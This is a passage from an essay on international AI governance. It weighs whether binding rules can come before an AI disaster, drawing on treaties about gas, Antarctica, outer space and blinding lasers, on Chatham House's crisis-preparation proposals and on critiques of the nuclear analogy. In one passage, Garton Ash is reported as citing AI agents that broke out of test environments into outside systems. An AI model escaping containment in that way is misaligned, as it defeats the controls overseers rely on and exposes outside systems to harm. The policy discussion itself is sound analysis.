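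A third argument is that governments write bad rules after a shock because they write them in a hurry. Chesterman predicted such a rush in 2021. The history of poison gas is evidence against this plausible argument, because the ban written after gas had been used in war was better drafted than the one written before. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand at Ypres, and Germany replied to protests that the ban covered only projectiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, agreed seven years after the First World War, banned the use of gas in war without that loophole. The major powers then mostly kept gas off the battlefields of the Second World War, though Scharre and Lamberth attribute this more to fear of retaliation, and to the knowledge that gas would not decide the war, than to the treaty.

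So the case for acting early rests mainly on irreversible harm and slow negotiation. The argument about haste adds rather little.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show what premise 2 requires. Suppose early rules cost £2 billion a year in inspectors, tests and delayed products. Suppose also that an AI disaster would cost £1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that the rules would halve that chance. The rules would then avert an expected loss of £5 billion a year (1% × 50% × £1 trillion), which is £3 billion more than they cost, so they would be worth having.

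| Invented case | Yearly chance of disaster without rules | Share of the risk that rules remove | Expected loss averted per year | Net gain after £2bn cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 50% | £5bn | £3bn |
| Low risk | 0.1% | 50% | £0.5bn | −£1.5bn |
| High risk | 2% | 50% | £10bn | £8bn |
| Badly aimed rules | 1% | 10% | £1bn | −£1bn |
| Rules that backfire | 1% | −10% | −£1bn | −£3bn |

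Nobody knows the yearly chance of an AI disaster, but a government needs to decide only whether it is above or below the break-even point. With rules that halve the risk, that point is £2 billion divided by £500 billion, which is 0.4%, or one in 250. If the government thought 0.1% and 2% equally likely, it should use the average, 1.05%, and adopt the rules, because the possible gain of £8 billion is much larger than the possible loss of £1.5 billion. Not knowing the probability is therefore no reason in itself to wait. But the decision does depend on how much weight the high estimates deserve, and people who disagree about AI risk give them different weights.

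The size of the loss can outweigh every other factor in the calculation. If the disaster would cost £100 trillion, the break-even chance falls to one in 25,000. This is probably the best way to understand "cannot afford to wait". It is also a reason to be suspicious of the argument, because anyone who assumes a large enough loss can justify almost any rule against almost any imaginable danger.

Poorly targeted rules change the answer more reliably. If the rules remove only a tenth of the risk, they cost more than they save in the starting case, and the chance of disaster would have to exceed 2% a year to justify them. If they increase the risk, for instance by pushing developers towards countries with no oversight, a higher chance of disaster weakens the case for them further.

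Early rules do tend to fit the technology poorly, because the people who write them have to guess how it will develop. The 1899 conference also banned the dropping of projectiles from balloons, for five years. Governments renewed the ban in 1907 and forbade the bombardment of undefended towns. The delegates did not foresee that defending any town against aircraft would be futile. In August 1914, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans work better when they address a weapon's purpose and leave out technical details that may change. An AI rule tied to a fixed amount of compute would have this problem if developers learned to build equally capable models with less.

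The example also shows that the case for starting negotiations early is much stronger than the case for adopting any particular rule early, a distinction Cooper does not make. With a 1% yearly risk, a government that waited for a clear warning and then negotiated for eight years, as long as the test ban took, would face about an 8% chance of the disaster happening before the treaty. Talks cost far less than £2 billion a year, and diplomats can correct a draft as they learn more.

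### Chesterman and Hall's agency

Chesterman and Hall added the institutional detail that Cooper left out. Both had served on the United Nations advisory body that argued in 2023 that AI was too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states. They published to coincide with the first session, in Geneva, of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a seat.

Chesterman and Hall name four problems. The first is speed, because AI advances faster than governments can pass laws, regulators can hire staff or courts can decide who is responsible. The second is fragmentation. The European Union, the United States, China and others are moving in different directions, while companies and harms cross borders, and most states will import rules they had no part in making. The third is accountability, because many leading companies ask for trust while resisting outside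 scrutiny and liability. The fourth is equity. Without deliberate effort, they argue, a few countries will capture the benefits of AI while many bear the risks.

Only the problem of speed is directly about acting before a disaster. The other three problems would be reasons for an international body even if no disaster were coming. Their case is therefore more robust than Cooper's, since someone who rejects premise 2 could still accept most of it. They also say that building guardrails before a disaster is "almost always cheaper" than repairing the damage, but give no figures, and the worked example shows how much the claim depends on the quality of the guardrails.

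Their International Artificial Intelligence Agency would gather evidence, support common standards, advise governments and give them a trusted place to share information about the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general models at any given time. It would not be a world government for AI. In 2021, Chesterman had outlined a stronger agency that would enforce "red lines". The newer version could grow out of the existing international network of AI institutes, which already works on shared methods of measurement.

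Chesterman and Hall would start without the United States and China because waiting for everyone would mean "paralysis", though they consider both powers indispensable in the long run. Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could begin. In their view, the main conflict is between public authorities and private companies rather than between China and the West, and every government has to deal with it.

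This plan is sensible for an agency that measures and advises, but it would work much less well for one that sets limits. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, observes that a weapons ban is hard to call successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make the weapon do not. A coalition without the United States and China, which dominate AI, could publish good safety standards but would have no way to apply them to the leading developers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reaches a similar view of the Geneva meeting. Its proposed "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives, cannot counter American and Chinese dominance but could help other countries develop shared safety baselines. The coalition would also have competition. According to Magliveras (2026), 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai on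 16 July to found a separate AI organisation at China's invitation.

Greminger would rather include both powers from the beginning. He supports a proposal for a light global compact with shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and a plan for collective response. He argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that this may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. His precedents include the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. They show that hostile states can cooperate, but in most of them the harm was already visible, and premise 3 needs examples of states agreeing in advance.

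### Three treaties that came first

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. They banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and allowed each other to send observers anywhere on it at any time. The seven that claimed parts of Antarctica also agreed not to enlarge their claims while the treaty was in force.

The two superpowers gave up very little under the treaty. Time's *Disarming the Penguins* reported that negotiations took only seven weeks, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union claimed any of the territory, and there were no military bases to remove. A draft American policy paper of May 1957, in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*, had described Antarctica as having "little or no present economic value". Beck points out that submarines and missiles then had limited range, though officials in several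 countries worried about military use. The countries with territorial claims had more to lose. According to Americas Quarterly, Argentina and Chile were so wary of surrendering their claims that they wanted the agreement to last only ten years. Latin American diplomats who later negotiated a nuclear-free zone for their own populated region dismissed the Antarctic one as covering "eternal snow", according to the Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*.

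Some people did want the weapons that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned from space. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction there, first in a UN resolution of 1963 and then in the treaty. The Arms Control Association counted 115 parties to the treaty as of June 2024. American experts had long thought that bombs in orbit were a bad idea. In 1955 the National Security Council judged that satellites would "always be a poor choice for the purpose" of attacking targets on Earth, and missiles could do the job better. But two Air Force generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, pressed for research on orbital bombing in 1958, and the deputy defence secretary had to forbid the Air Force to plan for it.

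President Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. They pointed out that nobody could detect a warhead once it was in orbit, and they feared that inspectors would learn about America's secret spy satellites. Porteous (2025) describes in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* how Kennedy overruled them and accepted a ban without inspections. He wanted to avoid the political trouble of Soviet bombs passing overhead, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. Giving up inspections made the agreement possible but left each side dependent on its own intelligence.

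The Soviet Union gave up even less than it appeared to. It developed a missile that would travel partway round the Earth in a low orbit before dropping its warhead. The Space Review reports that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, decided this did not break the treaty, because the weapon did not go into full orbit and the treaty did not forbid tests without a warhead. The Soviet Union could therefore sign the treaty and keep the space weapon it most wanted, although it abandoned the system within twenty years.

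The space ban was not entirely preventive either. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, and the radiation lasted for five years. President Eisenhower had proposed a ban in 1960, but the agreement came after Starfish Prime, which made the danger hard to ignore. The treaty is good evidence that governments can act on a warning that falls well short of a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that they can act with no warning.

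The third treaty, a protocol on blinding lasers, is the best example of a ban before first use. It bans the use or transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held its first meeting of experts on the subject in 1989, governments adopted the protocol in October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, the United States and China had been developing lasers to injure eyesight, so this time the leading states gave up something they had started to build.

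Militaries kept nearly every other use of lasers. The United States agreed on condition that it could go on using them for targeting, for measuring distance and against optical equipment. Armies could still dazzle an enemy temporarily, which often achieved the same result as blinding him. The ICRC expected a blinding laser to cost no more than an ordinary rifle and to spread quickly to terrorists and criminals, and its experts thought rich countries would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* criticises the protocol's odd result that a soldier may burn an enemy to death with a laser but may not use one designed to blind him.

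### Do states give up only what they don't want?

An obvious objection to these treaties is that states renounce in advance only what they do not yet want. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on taking warfare into new places, such as Antarctica and the moon, succeeded only where the military value was low and the rule was clear. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, similarly argues that the laser ban held because the weapon was not uniquely useful, everyone understood what it did, and the rule was narrow. She argued against using the ban as a model for autonomous weapons, which she thought clearly met only one of her twelve conditions for a successful ban, an active campaign by civil society.

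Frontier AI also meets few of the conditions on her list. It is useful for many things, governments and armies already use it, and there is no agreed definition of what a ban would cover. The American government certainly wants it. Greminger quotes Donald Trump as saying of the AI race, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

Supporters of early rules reply, partly convincingly, that these weapons were easy to give up because states acted early, and that this is the reason to seek bans before armies come to depend on a technology. Scharre and Lamberth accept that a new weapon can be easier to ban because no armed force relies on it yet and there may be no officials whose careers depend on it. The objection also overstates how little states wanted these weapons. The Space Review records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, sought a loophole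 in the space ban, and the New York Times reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon planned to put nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit. The State Department concluded that such a system would break the treaty, so a promise that had been easy to make now constrained American plans.

The laser case also shows that a state can want a weapon and still prefer that nobody had it. Such a state has much more reason to accept limits if it expects rivals and terrorists to catch up soon than if it expects to win the race.

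It is probably too late to agree on rules for frontier AI as a whole while governments still have little to lose. None of the three treaties required governments to restrain a product that their companies were already selling around the world. Premise 3 is much easier to defend for narrow rules on things that no major power relies on yet, such as models that would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or systems that their operators cannot shut down. Cooper's worry about AI falling into the wrong hands fits this narrower kind of rule. The United States or China would lose little by promising to keep its best models from terrorists, far less than it would by promising not to build better ones.

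## The view that only a shock will produce binding rules

In March 2026, a few months before it ran Cooper's essay, Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, which takes a much gloomier view than hers of the chances for rules that would require the great powers to give something up. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on many aspects of AI are "close to impossible" under present conditions, and that perhaps only a crisis will change those conditions. They don't want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". They advise preparing rules and institutions now, so that governments can use them quickly if one comes.

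If they are right, premise 3 of Cooper's argument is false for most of the important rules. Governments could not agree on those rules before a catastrophe, even if Britain chaired the meetings well.

### Why the talks are stuck

Wilkinson and colleagues mainly blame the failure on the incentives of the governments and companies involved, not on a lack of foresight, though they add that AI is still a side issue for many decision-makers and that the consequences of failing to govern it are poorly understood. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and Washington can regulate them at home, so it has no reason to accept limits from abroad. China could not accept outside inspectors who needed to see model weights and training methods. Both countries also believe that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability may gain an advantage that nobody can match. Investment is already large,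 with about $110 billion of reported private investment in the United States and a forecast $98 billion of AI investment in China for 2025, up 48% in a year. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology, which makes them less keen on strict rules.

International institutions are too weak to break this deadlock. The UN cannot overrule its members, and because it works by consensus, its texts tend to include only what the most reluctant government will accept. The United States has withdrawn from several international bodies, including the World Health Organization. The European Union passed an AI law, but few countries elsewhere have copied it.

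Private companies own the models, the chips and most of the information about what the models can do. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. By comparison, the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years. Regulators therefore rely heavily on what developers choose to tell them. Governments and the public also trust scientists and the media less than they used to, so they may not agree on what counts as evidence that an AI system is dangerous or that somebody has broken a rule.

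The claim about American incentives is overstated. Washington can regulate its own companies without a treaty, but it cannot regulate Chinese ones, and a treaty might give it a way to do so. As with blinding lasers, Washington might accept limits without a disaster if it expected to lose its lead.

A disaster would also affect some of these obstacles much more than others. Within days it could change what Washington and Beijing want, but it would not give regulators the staff or technical knowledge they lack, and it could easily worsen the disagreement about facts.

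### How a shock is supposed to work

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible shock that puts a problem at the top of the political agenda for a limited time. Such an event might lead to rules if, for example, AI systems used by many banks failed together and stopped card payments in several large countries for three days.

On this view, everyone would notice a shock at once, and nobody could dismiss the harm as speculation. People who had never cared about AI policy, such as shopkeepers and finance ministers, would demand action. Leaders who had seen only drawbacks in regulation would now see drawbacks in doing nothing too. Ministries and companies that usually block new rules would find it awkward to do so in public, and officials with emergency powers could act without their agreement. The opportunity would be brief, because the newspapers would move on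 and the companies would recover their influence. Governments would probably never agree on whatever they had left unfinished.

Wilkinson and colleagues name four conditions that decide whether lasting rules come out of this:

- **Framing.** People have to see the event as a danger that countries share. If they see it as one bank's mistake, they will expect that bank to fix it.
- **Legitimate authority.** Somebody has to take charge, and others have to accept their right to do so. Otherwise the response breaks up or stalls.
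- **Existing pathways.** Officials need laws, forums or emergency procedures through which to act. Crises speed these up but rarely create them from nothing.
- **Aligned incentives.** The main players must still gain from the rules once the panic is over. People who have long pushed for a particular policy, whom political scientists call policy entrepreneurs, can help by building coalitions that outlast the emergency.

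### Three crises

The paper's example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. The crisis began when the American market for risky mortgages collapsed, and it wiped out more than $2 trillion of assets worldwide. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to rescue banks and restore lending. After the crisis, the G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for managing the world economy, and governments set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and an international framework called Basel III made banks hold more capital against losses. Banks that pass a set score for the threat their failure would pose to the whole system now automatically face extra supervision and capital requirements.

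Chatham House attributes this to several advantages. All the major economies were suffering the same kind of harm at the same time, economists understood how it was spreading, and central banks already had the power to act. But poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in the new rules, and critics thought the response gave too much power to unelected experts.

Even this case did not produce binding international law. The Basel III standards bind banks only where governments write them into national law. Most major financial jurisdictions, including the United States and China, have followed them. This is fairly encouraging for AI, because it shows that rivals can follow common standards without a treaty, but it is weak evidence that a crisis produces treaties.

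WannaCry, the second case, was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In England, it disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in the National Health Service (NHS), and appointments and procedures had to be cancelled. The attack cost the NHS £92 million and about $8 billion worldwide. An independent researcher stopped it on the first evening by buying a web domain. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

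Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, and its new National Cyber Security Centre gained standing because its staff were competent. Internationally, WannaCry changed very little, because no institution had jurisdiction over it, though Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with helping to establish that states should not attack hospitals and other critical infrastructure. But a footnote in their paper dates the UN norms on state behaviour in cyberspace to 2015, two years before the attack. WannaCry may have made governments take those norms more seriously, but it did not produce them, and they remain voluntary.

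COVID-19 is the case in which a shock failed to unite governments under binding rules. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments responded differently. Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures, China confined people and tested whole communities, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus, with early success. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make countries follow its advice. Countries competed for vaccines and blamed each other for the outbreak. The WHO's members have since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but Chatham House considers its critical guidance, including on fair access to vaccines, either missing or non-binding.

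The official death toll from COVID-19 is about fifty times the usual estimate for Hiroshima. If the number of deaths moved governments to make rules, the pandemic should have produced a far stronger system than the bomb did. Wilkinson and colleagues think that a crisis is least likely to produce rules when people dispute its origin, distrust the experts, or can blame somebody in particular.

An AI disaster could easily have all of these features. Investigators might struggle to establish whether a model had failed, someone had misused it, or an operator had installed it badly. The people who understood the model best would probably work for the company that made it. A model usually comes from one company in one country, so there would be someone to blame. A failure of shared financial systems might resemble the 2008 financial crisis, but a pathogen that a terrorist had designed with a Chinese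 or American model would look much more like COVID-19.

### Rules drafted in advance

The paper's best-known recommendation is to write treaties before anyone is ready to sign them. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, under which countries agreed to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases common in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft had existed for years before it had enough political support, so countries could agree fairly quickly once it did.

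According to recommendations published by Chatham House, a ready-made AI treaty would need a settled core that states the main duties and how they work, plus separate modules that governments could choose from to suit the crisis. It should rely on existing enforcement mechanisms. Governments would agree "red lines" in advance, and crossing one would trigger particular actions. For example, evidence that somebody was using AI to design a biological weapon could create a duty to report it.

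National AI security institutes, which now mostly test models and do research, would get a formal role in emergencies and the funding to carry it out. Governments would define in law what counts as an AI emergency. During one, officials could demand data from companies, temporarily restrict the operation of an AI system, and contact their foreign counterparts through agreed channels. Courts would keep these powers in check. Companies would build in a "circuit breaker" that interrupts a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and a "kill switch" that stops or pauses the whole system. Governments would also set up emergency lines, like the one between Moscow and Washington after the Cuban missile crisis, and hold joint investigations so that countries could agree on what had happened.

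Organisations with quite different aims have given similar advice. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends "break-glass plans" for AI crises and technology for verifying possible agreements, according to a summary of its strategy in the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (Clark (2026), *Import AI 473*). RAND's goal is to secure an American advantage while keeping humanity safe, whereas Chatham House is interested in global coordination. Preparing for a crisis is attractive partly because a government can do it without choosing between these goals.

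The weakest part of the plan is that it postpones the hard questions. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle the main duties and the outline of enforcement in the draft, but would leave the difficult questions of enforcement, shared costs and sovereignty until governments approve the treaty. One of those questions is how to handle China's refusal to let inspectors see its model weights. A draft that leaves this open would save time on definitions and procedure, but governments would still have to argue about inspection during an emergency.

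The choice of partners is another difficulty. The paper suggests starting emergency teams among countries that already trust each other, such as the G7 or the Five Eyes. This is practical, and it would help those countries limit the damage. But if a team of American allies concluded that a Chinese model had caused a disaster, Beijing would be unlikely to accept the finding, and the plan would lose the shared view of the danger it depends on.

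### How often do crises fail?

Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three cases to show different kinds of response, and they say the cases are not a comprehensive audit of crises. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a crisis leads to lasting rules.

The share of lasting rules that followed a crisis is easily confused with the share of crises that led to lasting rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world had 200 serious crises over some period and created ten lasting sets of international rules, nine of them after a crisis. Then 90% of the rules followed a crisis, which seems to support the paper strongly, but only nine of the 200 crises, or 4.5%, led to lasting rules. A historian who looks backwards from successful rules will keep finding crises, but a minister who has just lived through a disaster needs to know how often crises lead to lasting rules, which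 three cases can't establish.

Serious crises are also so common that a historian can find one shortly before almost any agreement. Showing that a crisis was necessary therefore requires evidence that the agreement would have failed without it. The treaties on Antarctica and blinding lasers are counterexamples, though states gave up little in them. The Kigali Amendment is a bigger problem for the paper's argument. It is the paper's own model of a treaty kept ready for the right moment, yet it became binding after political support grew, without a disaster. The paper can fairly claim that binding rules on things powerful states want are rare, and that a shock is one way to get them.

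The cases also do little to show which conditions matter. Governments had nearly all the conditions the authors consider helpful in 2008 and almost none during the pandemic, so comparing the two cannot show which ones made the difference. The list of conditions also changes within the paper. The explanation of 2008 adds harm that falls equally on all the major powers, and the conclusion includes a fifth condition, new technical means of control. WannaCry is more informative because only some of the conditions were present. The attack had a clear technical cause and, at least in Britain, there were trusted experts, but no international body was in charge. It changed British institutions much more than international ones, which fits the authors' view that institutions have to exist beforehand. That result would also fit the simpler explanation that the attack did too little damage to move anyone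 except the countries it hit hardest.

Political scientist Thomas Birkland's *Focusing events, mobilization, and agenda setting* (1998), a study of natural disasters and oil spills in the United States, gives a further reason for caution. It found that such events draw in interest groups and change which issues dominate debate, but that some groups try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. The result depends a good deal on the kind of event and on how well people had organised around the problem beforehand. Birkland was studying how issues get onto the agenda in one country, which is much easier than agreeing a treaty between rivals.

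After an AI disaster, campaigners would say it revealed a danger in all frontier AI, while the company responsible would call it an isolated failure. Both sides would be ready to argue their case. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the technology industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Some companies might welcome a crisis as a reason for rules that suit them. Alex Krasodomski, one of the paper's authors, raised this danger in September 2026, when Anthropic was warning about the pace of AI development. He wrote in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that governments should take the warning seriously but should not let it become an excuse for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

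Others, like Chesterman, expect hasty decisions after a shock. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes that when everyone begins talking about an issue, the chance of rational decisions usually falls to zero. He was complaining about the sudden agreement that AI development should slow down. His claim is too strong as a general rule, because the reforms after 2008 were detailed and have lasted. The Chatham House paper argues more mildly that crises often produce some kind of governance but do not reliably produce good governance, so it favours drafting rules while things are calm.

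The size of the shock is a harder problem, and preparation does not solve it. The shock has to be big enough to change what powerful governments want, yet small enough to leave them able to act. WannaCry was probably too small, and even COVID-19, which was enormous, did not change what they wanted. If the first serious AI disaster were a permanent loss of control, there might be no governments left that could adopt a treaty prepared in advance. For anyone who thinks such a disaster is likely, a plan that begins after the crisis is of little use, apart from the parts meant to stop a crisis from spreading.

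### Garton Ash's darker view

The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) calls the Chatham House view "too optimistic" in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* He wrote the essay in August 2026 after talking to people in Silicon Valley, many of whom expected AI to begin improving itself within a couple of years. He puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90%, and cites recent cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside systems. He also fears that even an AI Hiroshima would not unite humanity "sufficiently" to deal with the danger.

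Garton Ash blames competition between companies for profit and between the United States and China for power. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose development a handful of states kept under tight control. This difference would also matter after an AI disaster, because a government that wanted to stop development would have to restrain private companies, each with a reason to say that its own models were safe and a rival had been careless. In 1945 the American government owned its bomb programme and could have ordered it to stop. More than a thousand people working at frontier AI companies had signed a letter calling for a deliberate slowdown. Garton Ash thinks they are obviously right but expects competition to hinder a slowdown.

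How states reacted would depend in large part on which of them suffered. If an AI disaster hurt the United States badly and China hardly at all, some people in Beijing might see a chance to catch up, and some in Washington would suspect that China had caused it. Both governments might conclude that they needed better AI for their own defence, which would speed up the race.

His fear is reasonable, but the evidence he gives for it is uneven. The misbehaving agents make a disaster seem more likely, which is little evidence of how governments would respond to one. His 90% is a personal estimate for "some disaster", which could include events much smaller than Hiroshima. Competition did not prevent the reforms after 2008, although banks compete for profit and the United States and China were already rivals. Countries could agree because they were all losing money at once and none expected to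 gain from the collapse. Competition is most likely to prevent an agreement when one side thinks the disaster has improved its position.

Garton Ash is also closer to Wilkinson and colleagues than "too optimistic" suggests. They cite climate change as a global danger that has produced only inadequate commitments, and accept that the same could happen with AI even after a shock. Garton Ash's word "sufficiently" allows for some new rules. The two sides disagree mostly about the odds, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

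### What Cooper and the pessimists can both use

Cooper and the Chatham House paper both argue that serious international rules have tended to follow shocks. Cooper's example is Hiroshima, and the paper's is the nuclear safety conventions adopted after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Cooper concludes that governments must make rules for AI before a shock this time, but the paper expects that they probably won't.

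For now, both conclusions lead to much of the same work. Britain could gather governments to define the most serious AI risks and draft rules for them. The draft would be the start of Cooper's agreement if the great powers accepted it, and Chatham House's ready-made treaty if they refused. Emergency lines and well-funded AI institutes would be useful in either case. They would be useful even if Garton Ash is right, because a government that can quickly find out what has gone wrong and order a company to switch off the system can limit the damage without anyone else's consent.

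The two plans need different texts. An agreement for Washington and Beijing to sign now would have to be modest, probably limited to narrow promises and some information sharing. A treaty meant for the weeks after a disaster could require inspections and limits on the most capable models, because governments would be newly frightened. If Britain prepared only the modest agreement, it would have nothing stronger ready when stronger rules became possible. But the talks Cooper wanted might never start if Britain opened with the strict treaty.

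## The view that nuclear weapons are the wrong model

Optimists and pessimists about early AI rules mostly agree that nuclear history is a fair guide but disagree about what it teaches. Other critics think it is the wrong history to consult. Most of them object to proposals that copy a nuclear institution, such as an "IAEA for AI", whereas Cooper's comparison concerns only the order of events. Someone who thinks an AI model has nothing in common with a warhead could still agree with her that governments should not wait for a disaster. A few of the objections do apply to her point about timing, and some of those support it. Gibbons makes a separate argument in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that the comparison also pushes policy in a bad direction.

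### A general-purpose technology

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, make the basic case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is not a weapon. It is useful in almost every industry, and even armed forces will probably use it mostly for jobs such as helping officers make decisions. Nuclear fission also has peaceful uses, but its most important use in world politics is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

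Critics of the comparison also think AI is much harder to restrict. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and both are scarce. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the best chips and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. A trained model is software, which people can copy without limit. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically been far less effective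 for software and data than for physical goods.

Finally, a country either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude bomb changes the country's standing in the world. AI is more like electricity or the machine gun because its value rises with its quality. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception, but call it an "ambiguous and unproven concept".

The point about access is largely right, though nuclear controls only slowed the spread of weapons, and nine states now have them. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls on chips can also cause delay, but perhaps not for as long. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, from August 1945 to August 1949. Ferguson reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, that Anthropic expected open-source models and foreign developers to match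 its Mythos model within six to 18 months. Such a short lead is a poor basis for a permanent inspectorate, though it is a good reason to act quickly.

Gradual improvement can also have sudden effects. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. A model slightly better than its predecessor may be the first able to break into a particular kind of computer, which would expose the owners of those computers to a sudden new threat.

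Horowitz and Kahn are less convincing when they compare AI with education. They point out that more physics PhDs would also make it easier for a country to get weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. But a physicist takes years to train and usually works for one employer, while a model can help millions of people on the day of its release. By contrast, Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, thinks people compare AI too readily with the Industrial Revolution and electrification, and that its systemic risks, brinkmanship and weak institutions look more like the early nuclear years.

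Almost all of this concerns what an institution could control, but one remark by Horowitz and Kahn is about timing. They write that the nuclear regime relied on a "unique global consensus on nuclear dangers", which they attribute to the destructive use of the technology. So they accept Cooper's premise 1, that agreement came after catastrophe.

People who hold this view would rather copy bodies that set standards for things many people already have, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Changing the model does not remove the problem that rules may come only after a disaster. Congress first required drug manufacturers to show that new medicines were safe in 1938, the year after a poisonous syrup killed more than 100 people. Aviation is more encouraging for Cooper. Without a particular crash to force them, governments agreed to create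 the international body in 1944 because they expected civil flying to grow after the war.

### Public release and private owners

The nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche argue in *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, that the public release of a capable AI model has no nuclear parallel. Companies sell access to some AI models by subscription and let people download others, whereas no government has made nuclear warheads available to the public.

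Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread reactors and training abroad in the 1950s, is probably the closest parallel, though not a very close one. The recipients were mostly governments and their institutions, and they accepted conditions on how they could use the equipment. An AI company can also impose conditions while it runs a model on its own computers, because it can monitor what customers do and cut them off. It loses that power when it publishes the model's weights.

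Ferguson accepts the difference but thinks the industry should correct it. He writes that the models "are not a consumer product" and that the leading developers should sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced ones to the public. When Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, it gave access to more than 50 large organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The limited release shows that a company can restrain itself for a while, but it is weak evidence that its rivals will. OpenAI stayed outside the scheme and proposed its own, and Ferguson suspects that Anthropic was partly showing its competitors how strong it was.

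On timing, the critics of the nuclear comparison strengthen Cooper's argument. Governments can dismantle a warhead years after they build it, but a rule about releasing a model is useless unless it exists before the release. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published the day after Cooper's essay, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. They add that release decisions can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

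Private companies own those laboratories, whereas governments built the bomb. Ferguson compares the companies to the five mafia families of New York, which the FBI could not restrain in the 1950s and 1960s. A treaty between states would have to change the behaviour of companies that had not signed it.

Nuclear history does include private firms, though, in the electricity industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, all the American companies that ran nuclear plants joined their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Ferguson quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who says such arrangements work because independent experts assess the companies, companies are worse off if they stay out, enough of them take part to prevent free-riding, and a regulator, insurer or court backs the experts' judgments. The institute seems a better model for AI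 developers than the IAEA, but it is an awkward example for Cooper because the utilities created it after an accident.

### A balance that keeps moving

A nuclear treaty can limit the number of missiles, and a missile changes little from one year to the next, but AI has nothing as stable to count. Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, argues that lasting stability will come only from control "of the continuum", not from a negotiated balance of power like those over nuclear weapons. This seems to mean that a country has to keep its position as the technology advances, because there is no level at which everyone can stop.

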